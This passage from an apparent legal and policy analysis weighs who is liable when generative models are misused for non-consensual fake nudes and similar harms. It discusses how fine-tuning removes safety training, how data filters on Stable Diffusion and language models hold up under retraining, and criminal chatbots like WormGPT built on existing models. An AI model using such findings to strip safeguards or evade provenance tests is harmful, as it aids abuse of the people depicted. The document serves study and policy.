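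The Wyoming and Wisconsin plaintiffs have the simplest case because the adults they accuse used Grok itself, and xAI was its base developer, host and deployer. Only the Tennessee claims and San Francisco's case raise the problem of dividing responsibility along the chain.

### What the four views would decide

A rule based on intent would easily hold the San Francisco operators responsible, because they advertised the wrongdoing and a site made to undress people in photos has little lawful use. It would also clear the open-source developers whom Chiu left out of his lawsuit, unless someone found evidence that they wanted their models used this way.

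Whether xAI is liable depends on what intent the law requires. Its "spicy" mode shows that it wanted customers to make sexual pictures, which is lawful for fictional adults, but not that it wanted pictures of real people or children. Stronger evidence would be an email showing that its sales staff knew a customer was an undressing app and sought its business anyway. Justice Sotomayor's approach in Cox, which lets a court infer intent from near certainty, would help the plaintiffs more than Justice Thomas's, though neither directly governs claims outside copyright.

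Stability would probably escape liability, even if the plaintiffs proved that it loosened its safeguards to win back users who disliked them. Many of those users wanted lawful nudity or better drawings of people, so the decision is poor evidence that Stability wanted abuse. The result is more awkward for a company that licenses access. If xAI had sold the same access without any "spicy" advertising, it would have had a much better defence, despite having the same records and the same power to stop the app.

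A duty of care over foreseeable misuse would make both companies liable if plaintiffs proved that reasonable precautions were available and would have made a difference. That looks fairly easy to prove against xAI. NPR found that Google's and OpenAI's chatbots refused to edit a photograph to put a woman in a bikini, which suggests that a safer service was feasible. But those refusals came in 2026 and don't prove what was standard when the Tennessee pictures were made.

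Against Stability, the plaintiffs can point to a safer design that the company itself had released, Stable Diffusion 2, which was trained on filtered data. Claimants rarely have such good evidence of a reasonable alternative design. The plaintiffs still need to know which version the app used, because their two accusations concern different releases. If it used version 1, the later loosening of safeguards is irrelevant, and Stability can also argue that CompVis published the original weights, as the English judge found in the Getty case. If it used a newer version, the accusation about the early models' training data is much weaker.

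Stability would also argue that the operator could have used an older copy of the model. San Francisco's complaint supports that defence, since Chiu alleged that early releases and their derivatives keep circulating after developers add safeguards. The defence is much weaker if Stability was also responsible for the older copy, because a company should not be able to excuse one careless release by pointing to an earlier one.

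Awkwardly, the duty of care turns a developer's attempt at a safer model into evidence against the developer. A company that had never tried filtering could argue that nobody knew whether it would work, while Stability would have to explain why it stopped. Stability might have a good explanation, because a filter that spoils lawful pictures makes the model less useful, and the negligence test takes that into account. Even so, a cautious lawyer might advise the next developer not to release a filtered version unless it is sure it will keep the filter.

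San Francisco sued the operators, which fits the view that responsibility follows control, because they chose the model, set the price and could refuse a photograph. On the same view, the app's operator would be the first party responsible in the Tennessee case, but the reports do not name the app and it is not among the defendants. If the app ran on Grok, xAI would also be responsible, because it was running the model. If the app ran on Stability's weights, responsibility would pass to whoever adapted and operated them, and Stability would be responsible at most for defects already present when it published them.

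The girls' chance of compensation would depend on a purchasing decision they knew nothing about. With one supplier, they could sue a solvent company that handled the pictures, while with the other they would perhaps have only an untraceable app and a young man under arrest. Treating the two companies differently is fair to the companies, because one of them could have stopped the app, but it is hard to explain to the girls, who suffered the same injury either way. Cumulative responsibility would reduce this disparity, since the girls could then sue Stability as well.

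A duty on hosts adds least here. Neither San Francisco nor the Tennessee plaintiffs sued a model-sharing site. If the app used Grok, no host distributed the model, because xAI kept it private. If the app used a derivative of Stable Diffusion, a host may have supplied the file, but a claimant would have to show which file the app ran and that the host had reason to remove it. Most versions of the duty would not require a host to remove general-purpose Stable Diffusion, but they would require it to remove a derivative labelled as an undressing tool.

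Login and payment companies had a clearer role than model hosts. The San Francisco sites let people log in with Google, Discord or Apple accounts and took payment through services such as PayPal. Chiu alleged that some also accepted cryptocurrency. The login and payment companies could identify the sites by visiting them, without judging a model file. A duty limited to model hosts would miss these companies, which had a continuing relationship with the operators, and fall on a host that may have had no contact with them since a single download. On these facts, cutting off logins and payments looks more useful than policing model files, at least until an operator moves entirely to cryptocurrency.

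### Minnesota's ban on undressing tools

Minnesota's legislature avoided many of these problems of proof by regulating the tool that the public uses. Its ban on undressing services took effect on 1 August 2026. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes it as the first outright state ban, though Texas and California had already passed laws aimed at operators.

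A person shown in such a picture can sue for up to three times her actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees, according to the Minnesota House Research Department's *Chapter 72* (2026). The text published by the Minnesota Legislature lets the state attorney general seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. One use could therefore cost an operator five times what Briver paid for two sites. The claimant does not need to show how the model was trained or which company made it.

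The law's exemption for tools that need substantial skill probably covers Stability's weights on their own, but not an app that makes them easy to use. That puts the duty on the last business in the chain. The duty can also apply to a general-purpose service. Attorney General Keith Ellison counts xAI's image generator, Grok Imagine, among the undressing apps, although people use it for many other things. The defence that protected Sony's video recorder, that it had substantial lawful uses, would not by itself be enough for a service that will also undress people.

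xAI sued to block the law on 27 July 2026 and two days later asked for an emergency order against its enforcement. A judge refused on 31 July, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge denies X.AI's attempt to stop Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). Refusing an emergency order lets a law take effect but does not settle whether it is constitutional.

The law is hard to enforce against anonymous operators, a problem San Francisco also ran into. A $500,000 penalty deters them much less than it deters a company like xAI, which has offices, assets and a reason to obey. A Minnesota girl whose classmate used an app like the one in Tennessee could sue its operator without knowing what model it ran, but she would first have to find out who the operator was.

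## Whether precautions in the base model survive modification

To win against the base developer, the woman in the example has to name something the developer should have done differently before release. Without an effective precaution, a negligence claim has no breach and a design-defect claim has no reasonable alternative design. If the hobbyist could undo any safeguard in an evening, the woman could argue only that the developer should not have published the weights at all, an argument few courts are likely to accept. The duty would then have to fall on someone further down the chain. If some safeguards survive modification, a court can ask whether the developer used them.

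*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that safety training tends to suppress an ability without removing it, so further training can remove a model's refusals. Leaving the material that teaches the ability out of the training data looks more promising, because a modifier would then have to teach it to the model from scratch. How well this precaution holds up depends on how much work that takes.

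### The Stable Diffusion 2 filter

Stable Diffusion 1 was trained on LAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images that included pornography and some CSAM. In November 2022, three months after version 1, Stability AI released version 2, using LAION's own filter to remove adult images from the training data. OpenAI had already reported filtering sexual images from the training data of DALL-E 2, the image generator it released that April.

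Many users disliked version 2. One called the change "censorship", according to Michigan Public, and others complained that the model was also poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles. In July 2023 Stability released SDXL, whose technical report gave no details about sexual images in the training data.

*Video Deepfake Abuse*, by researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, MIT and other institutions, compared the three generations on Civitai. The researchers searched for pictures using the words "nsfw", "nude" and "naked", and counted the fine-tuned models tagged as sexual content.

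| Version | Sexual images in training data | Search hits for sexual pictures | Derivatives tagged as sexual | Sexual derivatives per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Included | At least 179,345 | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Filtered | 128 | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | Not disclosed | At least 300,000 | 19,015 | 69 |

The last column implies that version 2 had only about 930 non-sexual derivatives, against about 75,700 for version 1. Sexual derivatives were about 200 times rarer for version 2 and other derivatives about 80 times rarer, so most of the drop in sexual derivatives comes from people avoiding version 2 altogether. The filter may be one reason they avoided it, but the researchers acknowledge that changes to the model's architecture and the community's preferences may also have contributed.

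Tests that only prompt the models show a smaller effect. In *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), version 1.4 produced inappropriate pictures for 35% of sexual prompts and version 2 for 29%. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) found that version 2.1 made fewer sexual pictures than version 1.5 but still made some, and that SDXL was safer than either. The SDXL result complicates the allegation in the class action against Stability that the company removed its safeguards. Still, a model that rarely produces nudity from a plain prompt can be easy to retrain to produce it.

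Neither kind of evidence shows how many fake nudes the filter prevented. Civitai's tag covers lawful pictures of invented people as well as abuse, and anyone who disliked version 2 could keep using version 1.

The most direct test of whether such filters survive retraining suggests that they do not. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) examined a proposal to remove all pictures of children from training data, so that a model could not combine children with adult nudity. They tested it with a harmless stand-in, pictures of children wearing glasses. The best of more than 20 detection methods found only 94% of the children in a dataset. Even when the filter was perfect, further training restored the ability to produce the stand-in pictures, and the researchers concluded that filtering offers "no protection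 to open-weight models". Filtering also made the models worse at drawing playgrounds and young women.

Creţu and colleagues did not test a nudity filter, but their result probably applies to one, since pictures of naked adults are at least as easy to find. *Video Deepfake Abuse* gives a more hopeful account of methods that suppress an ability after training. It cites one that withstood up to 2,500 steps (small adjustments of the weights) of retraining on sexual content, while the model could still learn from harmless pictures.

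A developer's statement that it filtered its data is weak evidence by itself. Alibaba's report on Wan 2.1, a video model, has one sentence about filtering. In a sample of Reddit, the Wan family accounted for 40% of search hits in sexual forums and 16% in general ones. None of the developers of ten popular open-weight video models reported testing their models' ability to generate sexual content after fine-tuning. The fact that this omission is common would not excuse them in a negligence case, because Judge Learned Hand held in 1932, in a case about tugboats without radios, that a whole industry can be careless.

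### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of language models

The effects of filtering training data have lasted longer in text models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, leaving out documents on biology that could help someone build a weapon. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests.

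The researchers then retrained the models on the kind of text they had filtered out. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models remained resistant after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Casper also co-led the Stable Diffusion comparison, so two of the main pieces of evidence for filtering share an author.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not many, because anyone able to run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect data to be the real obstacle. The biology collection they used belongs to a larger set of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Data is hardly an obstacle for fake nudes, because the hobbyist needs only thirty photographs from a social media page, and pornography is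 free online.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, improved on simple filtering by removing individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. On medical text, their largest filtered model did no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of about 30. Their approach was also ten times more robust to retraining than a leading method for removing knowledge after training.

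In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found that filtering alone can be fragile. A filtered model with a billion parameters needed about 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. When they also pushed the model away from medical knowledge at regular intervals during training, it needed 2.1 million tokens and lost little general ability.

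The difference between 100,000 and 300 million tokens is partly due to measurement. A model as small as Glarou and Jaggi's knows little medicine even without a filter, so the level it had to reach was low. O'Brien and colleagues tested a model nearly seven times as large on exam questions. In both later papers, the new method protected larger models better, which is encouraging because commercial models are far larger. But a court would want results from a model like the one in the case.

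Filtering has two other limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer dangerous questions when the prompt contained the necessary passage, as it might in an app that searches the web. They also suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but doubt that it prevents general tendencies such as toxic language or willingness to go along with a harmful request. The ability to draw naked bodies is specific knowledge too, but anyone who modifies the model can find the material to teach it.

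### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot applied data removal to Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models. Moonshot's product site, Kimi, describes it as the company's earlier model K3 with much more training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this extra training unintentionally increased the model's hacking ability, because the general data included security material and the practice tasks included security exercises. Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

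To measure the effect of these cuts, Moonshot also trained a version without them. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this version solved 90.5% of tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released model solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%. The extra training therefore added about 57 points, and the cuts removed 9.5 of them, about a sixth. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that government evaluators had already judged K3 able to attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it initial access.

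In a lawsuit, a claimant could argue that Moonshot's comparison shows a developer can measure a precaution before release, so a company that never tried has no excuse. A developer could use the same figures to argue that coding and hacking overlap too much for a filter to separate them. The comparison also covers only the model as released, so it does not show how much retraining it would take to restore the missing 9.5 points, which a claimant would need to know in a case about a derivative.

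### Inherited and added abilities

How long a filter lasts matters only for abilities the base model would have had without the filter. A modifier can also add new abilities, and a court can often tell the two apart by having an expert run the unmodified base model.

GPT-4chan's harmful behavior came almost entirely from fine-tuning. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, on more than 100 million posts from the politics board of 4chan, a forum notorious for racist abuse. He then ran bots on the board, where they posted thousands of messages. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, later blocked downloads. GPT-J already wrote fluent English, and training on the 4chan posts would have taught it to write abuse even if EleutherAI had removed every hateful page from its own training data.

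In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks reported that two criminal chatbots sold under the name WormGPT ran on existing models. One passed its requests to xAI's Grok, and the other used Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The sellers had added mainly their own instructions. The ability to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords, came from the underlying models.

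Mistral is not careless just because a modified model inherited an ability from its base model. Writing a convincing phishing email takes the same skill as writing a convincing email from a bank, so Mistral could not have filtered one out and kept the other. The claimant needs to identify an ability that came from the base model and that the developer could reasonably have left out.

| Product | Inherited from the base model | Added later | What the base developer could have left out |
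|---|---|---|---|
| Fake nude from an unfiltered image model | Naked bodies and faces in general | One woman's appearance | Sexual pictures, though a modifier can train them back in |
| Fake nude from a filtered image model | Clothed people | Nudity, then one woman's appearance | Nothing more without excluding people |
| GPT-4chan | Fluent English | The abuse | Hateful text, with little effect |
| WormGPT on Mixtral | Persuasive writing and coding | Instructions and customers | Perhaps some material on attacks, but not the writing |

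The cases in the first two rows could produce the same picture. In the first, the base developer supplied most of what the hobbyist needed. In the second, someone had to train the model to generate nudity before the hobbyist's file could be used for abuse, and whoever did so is responsible for that step. A filter that others can undo may therefore still protect the developer from liability, even if the woman is no better off.

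Kimi K3.1 Pro complicates the test because its hacking ability was a by-product of training for other things. A company that fine-tunes another company's model on ordinary coding work could likewise make it better at hacking without intending to. The base developer would have a good defence to a claim because the fine-tuning added the ability, but the fine-tuner might not have known there was anything to test for.

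### The wrongdoer who would have used another model

Even if the woman proves that the developer could have filtered its data and that the filter would have made the hobbyist's work harder, the developer can reply, often plausibly, that the hobbyist would have used another model. Anyone put off by Moonshot's cuts, for example, could download DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model that scored 85.7% on the same test, according to Constantin.

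*Video Deepfake Abuse* calls this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and rejects it, because many people who make fake nudes are teenagers with little technical skill, and some will give up if making them gets harder. It cites research which found that removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, although determined users could still find the files.

The comparison works better for people who download models themselves than for customers of undressing apps. An app's operator chooses the model once for thousands of customers, has a financial reason to look for the most permissive one, and can switch without customers noticing. Filtering by one developer may therefore deter amateurs but barely affect the businesses that do much of the harm.

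Some offenders compare products. The police told the Wyoming plaintiff in the Grok case that her stepfather had used Grok because it was more responsive than other AI models, according to her lawyer. That suggests he would have kept looking if Grok had refused him. It also suggests that the other models' safeguards had some effect, and that he might have run out of options if every company had used similar ones.

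Substitution weakens a claim most on causation. Under the Hand formula, a precaution can be worth taking even if it would prevent only some of the harm, but an individual claimant normally has to prove that it would more likely than not have prevented her own injury. Suppose people used one model to make fake nudes of 1,000 women, and a filter would have stopped 300 of the pictures because their makers would have given up. Leaving out the filter might well be careless, yet each woman can show only a 30% chance that she would have been spared, so all 1,000 would lose. If the filter would have stopped 600, all of them could win, including the 400 whose pictures someone would have made anyway.

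Courts have ways round this problem, but none fits well. If two carelessly set fires merge and burn down a house, and either alone would have destroyed it, neither person responsible can avoid liability by blaming the other. That rule requires both fires to have been burning, and the rival model in the developer's defence was never used on the woman's photographs. Some American states let a patient win damages for a lost chance when a doctor's carelessness reduced the odds of survival. On that approach, a woman who lost a 30% chance of avoiding a $100,000 injury would receive $30,000, but courts have mostly limited the rule to medical cases.

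A claimant can also offer evidence of what this hobbyist would probably have done, instead of relying on averages. His messages might show that he tried a filtered model first and gave up on it, or that he had never trained a model before and followed a guide written for this one. Such evidence could get her past 50%, but she would have to find him first.

Public enforcement may avoid the difficulty of proving causation. Arkansas's Act 827 of 2025 lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of image-generation technology used to make a deepfake if the developer lacked "reasonable safeguards". On that wording, the state would have to identify the model but apparently not prove that safeguards would have made the culprit give up. A court applying the Act to open weights would still have to decide how much retraining a safeguard must withstand to count as reasonable.

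## What each rule does to precaution, release and compensation

Economists who study accident law consider the total cost of accidents and of efforts to avoid them, whereas a court judges one defendant's conduct after one injury. Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should aim to minimize that total. One way is to put liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent the harm at the least expense. That party will then compare the cost of a precaution with the damages it would otherwise pay.

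Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyzed liability when more than one party can reduce the risk of harm. If drivers can slow down and pedestrians can look before crossing, a rule that gives only drivers a reason to take care misses an easy precaution by pedestrians. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, restate both principles for AI: liability should fall on the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and on each party that can reduce it.

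### Ten harmful derivatives

Suppose hobbyists make ten harmful derivatives of one image model, and each derivative does $1 million of damage. The base developer could spend $1 million to filter its training data, which would stop 40% of the harm. The host could spend $1 million to screen uploads, which would stop 60% of whatever harm remained.

With neither precaution, the total cost is $10 million. With the filter alone, $6 million of harm remains and the total is $7 million. With screening alone, $4 million of harm remains and the total is $5 million. With both, the remaining harm is $10 million × 0.6 × 0.4, or $2.4 million, and adding the $2 million cost of the two precautions gives a total of $4.4 million.

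The host can prevent harm for about 17 cents per dollar avoided, compared with 25 cents for the developer. A rule that made only the party who can prevent harm most cheaply liable would leave the total cost of precaution and harm at $5 million. Adding the developer's filter prevents another $1.6 million of harm for $1 million, so it is still worthwhile.

That changes if people who dislike the filter switch to another model. Suppose the filter then stops only 10% of the harm. Both precautions together now cost $5.6 million, and screening alone is best. The filter is worth its price only if it stops more than 25% of the harm when the host screens, or more than 10% when the host doesn't. How much care the law should expect of a base developer therefore depends partly on how well hosts screen.

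If the hobbyists carry the whole liability, suing all ten recovers at most $200,000 of the $10 million, because each of them owns $20,000. Neither company then has any reason to spend money on a filter or on screening. A simple reading of Calabresi still supports this rule, because the hobbyists are the cheapest preventers and could have prevented the harm for free by not making the files.

Liability does not do much to deter hobbyists either. Shavell described this as the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Liability gives someone who can lose only $20,000 no more reason to avoid a million-dollar harm than a $20,000 one. If victims find one hobbyist in ten, the expected liability is about $2,000. Prison can deter people who have no money, but that also depends on the police finding them.

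| Who is liable | Precautions taken | Total cost | Most that victims recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuners only | None | $10m | $0.2m |
| Fine-tuners, and the base developer if careless | Filter | $7m | $0.2m |
| Fine-tuners, and the host if careless | Screening | $5m | $0.2m |
| Fine-tuners, and the developer and host if careless | Both | $4.4m | $0.2m |
| Developer and host pay half each, careful or not | Screening | $5m | $4m |

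Under the rule that prevents the most harm, victims receive almost no compensation. A company that has taken a worthwhile precaution has not been careless, so victims of the remaining $2.4 million of harm can collect only from the hobbyists.

The last rule compensates every victim, but under it the developer leaves out the filter. The filter costs $1 million and, once the host screens, would save the developer only $800,000 by cutting its half of the damages from $2 million to $1.2 million. Negligence avoids this problem because a careless developer pays for all the harm its carelessness caused, here $1.6 million.

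These figures are invented, and a real court would have to estimate them from poor evidence. If it sets the standard of care too high or too low, companies will spend the wrong amount.

### How developers and specialists divide the work

Base developers often sell access to the companies that adapt their models, and because the two negotiate, a rule aimed at one can change what the other does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, modelled the relationship as a game between a "generalist", who makes the base model, and a "specialist", who adapts it to one field. They first agree how to share the revenue, then the generalist invests in the model, and then the specialist decides whether to improve it further. Some specialists contribute work, some sell the model as they received it, and others stay out.

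Two years later the same researchers added a regulator. In Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, the simplest version of the game has one quality, safety, and each player earns its share of the revenue minus the cost of its own work:

- Generalist's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here β₀ is the safety level the generalist reaches, β₁ is the safety level of the finished product, δ is the generalist's share, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the costs. Because costs rise with the square of the improvement, each further improvement costs more than the one before.

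In the worked case, r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1, and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. When the regulator requires only the specialist to reach 0.49, safety falls to 0.49, even though the product was already safer than the rule requires.

An even split of revenue shows why. Without the rule, each player adds 0.25 to safety and earns about 0.19. With it, the generalist can skip safety work, because the specialist must now reach 0.49 alone or leave the market. The specialist does so and barely breaks even, while the generalist's profit rises to about 0.25. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the game, some weak rule on the specialist backfires for any revenue split that gives both players a share.

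Rules on both players can do much better. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles, and with an even split each earns 0.25. Mutual promises could not have produced this result, because the specialist would have gained by stopping short of 1 once the generalist had reached 0.5.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one provider selling access to several competing firms. Minimum standards never reduced safety in this model, whether they applied to the provider or to the firms, though very strict ones could drive the provider out. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' results to their cost formula and their omission of competition between firms. The provider may still do too little, because its safety work benefits every customer and it recovers only part of that benefit in fees. Making the provider liable for accidents,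 in an extension of the model, gives similar results because the fees adjust.

The backfiring result therefore depends on the form of the model. The finding that upstream companies may underinvest when only their customers are held responsible for accidents is more robust, because both models produce it.

Neither model fits a free download well. If the generalist's share δ is zero, the first formula leaves it with costs and no revenue, so it would do no safety work, regardless of which rule applied to the specialist. If it were forced to meet a standard, it would not publish. This prediction is too bleak, because real developers also publish to build a reputation or to sell related services. Still, the problem is real, because a developer that earns nothing from derivatives has no fee to raise when the law makes it pay for the harm they cause.

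The models also assume that safer products earn more. That is true of Tsoy's example, a travel agency whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice. But the customers of an undressing app are paying for the harm itself, and no bargain between the app's operator and its supplier will take into account the woman whose photograph is used.

### Liability and the decision to publish

In the 2024 debate over California's SB 1047, opponents argued that liability for derivatives would end open release. Meta warned that the bill would endanger open models that start-ups and small businesses rely on. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune that nobody can predict every use of a model, and that the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down would devastate open-source developers. Supporters pointed to the bill's cost threshold and its reasonable-care standard.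 After an amendment, the shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer still controlled. Anthropic, which had criticised an earlier draft, concluded that August that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Because of Governor Newsom's veto, nobody has seen how a large developer behaves under such a duty. Later evidence is indirect, but it suggests that other factors have mattered more. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that American companies had few strong domestic open models to build on. Meta had indefinitely delayed its largest Llama 4 model, reportedly because its own staff doubted it was enough of an improvement, and Google's Gemma 3 family stopped at 27 billion parameters. No American statute then held developers responsible for derivatives in general, so such a statute cannot explain the shortage.

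Legal uncertainty sometimes leads developers to withhold weights. Meta's licences for the versions of Llama that can read images exclude companies and individuals based in the EU, and Meta blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation. That dispute was more about the use of personal data in training than harm done with derivatives, but it is the clearest case of a large developer withholding open weights for legal reasons. By contrast, Moonshot cut hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro and still published the weights.

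The kind of liability can determine whether a developer publishes its model. In the example of the ten derivatives, a duty of reasonable care costs the developer $1 million, the price of the filter. Strict liability for all harm costs it $7 million, because it must also pay for the $6 million of harm that the filter misses. A developer that expects to gain $3 million from publishing would publish under a duty of reasonable care but withhold the weights under strict liability. If the model is worth $50 million to honest users, strict liability leaves the public worse off, even though it seems generous to victims.

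A duty of care can have the same effect if developers don't know what it requires. A developer that fears a court will later call its filter inadequate faces something close to the $7 million. Courts or legislators could reduce that fear by saying in advance which tests and filters are enough, though the list would soon go out of date.

### Insurance and compensation funds

Insurance could replace an unpredictable damages bill with a yearly premium, and it could also encourage precautions. If the developer in the example were strictly liable, an insurer that expected to pay out $10 million without the filter and $6 million with it could take $4 million off the premium for installing the $1 million filter.

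The insurer has to know the risk to offer that discount. A company that sells access can tell the insurer about its customers and charge risky ones more. A company that gives its weights away can do neither, and it has no sales revenue to pay the premium.

Insurers also set prices from past losses, and companies publish little about their losses. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared AI incidents with the risk warnings that listed companies file with US regulators. For half of the 1,901 incidents they could match, the company had not warned of that kind of harm before the incident and did not do so in its next filing. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The filings covered most system failures, which tend to hurt the company, and almost none of the harms to society at large. Since January 2026, standard policy wording from Verisk, which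 drafts forms for American insurers, has let them exclude generative AI claims from ordinary business cover.

Insurance gives victims the least help in the cases where they most need it. Liability policies generally don't cover harm that the policyholder causes on purpose, so the hobbyist's policy would not cover harm from a file he made to produce fake nudes. A legislature could require app companies to insure against their users' misconduct, much as drivers must carry insurance. That would help victims with claims against an established company that runs a general image app, but an undressing business that the law already bans will not apply for a policy.

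A fund that pays victims directly would not depend on anyone's insurance policy. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, suggests American precedents for harm that involves many parties. A tax on every vaccine dose pays for injuries that the vaccine is presumed to have caused, and about 60% of the awards are settlements in which the government makes no finding on cause. Nuclear operators must contribute to pooled insurance. Hilbert proposes such schemes in addition to liability for fault.

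A fund would suit the woman in the photograph, who could claim without finding the hobbyist or naming the model. It is weaker at preventing harm. A flat levy costs the same whether or not a developer filters its data, and a levy on sales would miss free downloads. Somebody would also have to decide whether base developers, hosts or apps pay, which brings back the dispute the fund was meant to avoid.

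### Cursor and the missing base model

Every one of these rules except a fund depends on knowing which companies were in the chain, and a base model can easily go unmentioned. On 19 March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes AI coding tools, launched a model called Composer 2. More than a million people used Cursor's products every day, according to *Beyond the source code* (Yuskeselieva, 2026). The announcement did not mention that Cursor had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot.

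A developer called Fynn found out within hours. VentureBeat reports that Fynn routed the traffic between Cursor's program and its servers through a proxy, a program that let Fynn read it, and saw a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5". Cursor's previous model had blocked such interception, and Cursor soon blocked it again. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reported the company's confirmation on 23 March. A co-founder conceded that not naming the base model had been a mistake. Moonshot did not object, because Cursor had licensed access through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) now names Kimi K2.5 and describes the further training on code.

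Cursor harmed nobody by this, but the episode bears on who would be responsible if Composer 2 did cause harm. Cursor said that about a quarter of the computing power behind the model went into training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and the rest into its own training. If so, Cursor used three times as much as Moonshot, which is nine times the level at which the European Commission treats a modifier as the provider of a new model. A customer who knew nothing of Kimi could not have judged whether a fault came from Moonshot's training or Cursor's. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that whoever controls a layer of an AI system should answer for failures in it, which assumes that outsiders can tell the layers apart.

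Usually nobody can trace an app back to its base model. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see its own supply chain, typically just past the firms it has contracts with. Yuskeselieva cites an audit in which only 5.75% of applications preserved the required notices of the models inside them. The base model can also change between the harm and the lawsuit, and a victim needs to know which one the app was running on the day of the harm. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cursor told two committees of the US House of Representatives it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models.

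Fynn succeeded because of an oversight at a company with a reputation to protect. The operator of an undressing app has much stronger reasons to hide its supplier.

### Tests that identify a model's parent

Someone who has a model's weights can compare them with those of possible parent models. An app's weights stay on its own servers, so researchers have developed tests that need only the model's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that sends a suspect model many varied prompts and counts how often it continues them as the possible parent does. Unrelated models sometimes agree by chance, so the test also measures agreement with models known to be unrelated, and counts a match only if it is clearly closer.

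*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether one model descends from another, using multiple-choice questions that the parent confidently gets wrong in ways unrelated models rarely do. Shared mistakes are better evidence of descent than shared right answers. In one example, a descendant of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as its parent on 39 of 40 such questions, while an unrelated model did so on 10. Across 770 pairs of models, the test identified 87.8% of related pairs and wrongly linked 1% of unrelated ones.

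That may be good enough for a civil court, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. If an app is known to run on a derivative of one of 20 base models, all equally likely before the test, and the test points to one of them, it is right about 82% of the time. But Zhang and colleagues assumed that the operator does nothing to defeat the test. An operator who expects a lawsuit might filter out strings of odd multiple-choice questions.

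A developer can run a stronger test for descendants of its own models. Language models best memorise the data they saw last in training, so a descendant carries a faint trace of the order of its parent's training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested for that trace in more than 40 fine-tuned models. In all but six, the probability of so strong a match arising by chance was at most about one in 100 million. The test requires the order of the training data, which most developers keep private. A developer will gladly use the test to enforce its licence, but not when it faces a damages claim, unless a court orders it to hand over the records.

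Similarity alone does not show which model came first, which matters to a claimant because a dangerous ability can pass only from parent to child. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) infers the direction from how well each model predicts the examples used in fine-tuning, since a child inherits its parent's improvement on them. In families of seven to nine models, the method identified the right parent 74% of the time when tested with the fine-tuning examples themselves, while guessing would have been right about 17% of the time in a family of seven. With other examples of the same kind, it still did better on average than comparing the models' outputs. It requires a list of the tasks used in fine-tuning and does not handle merged models.

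All four methods are for language models. The woman has a single picture, made on a site that may have closed, by an image model that may combine several others. Her best evidence would be the app company's records, if it kept any. A duty to record which model made each picture would cost a legitimate app very little and would settle most of these questions.

### When nobody can prove which model it was

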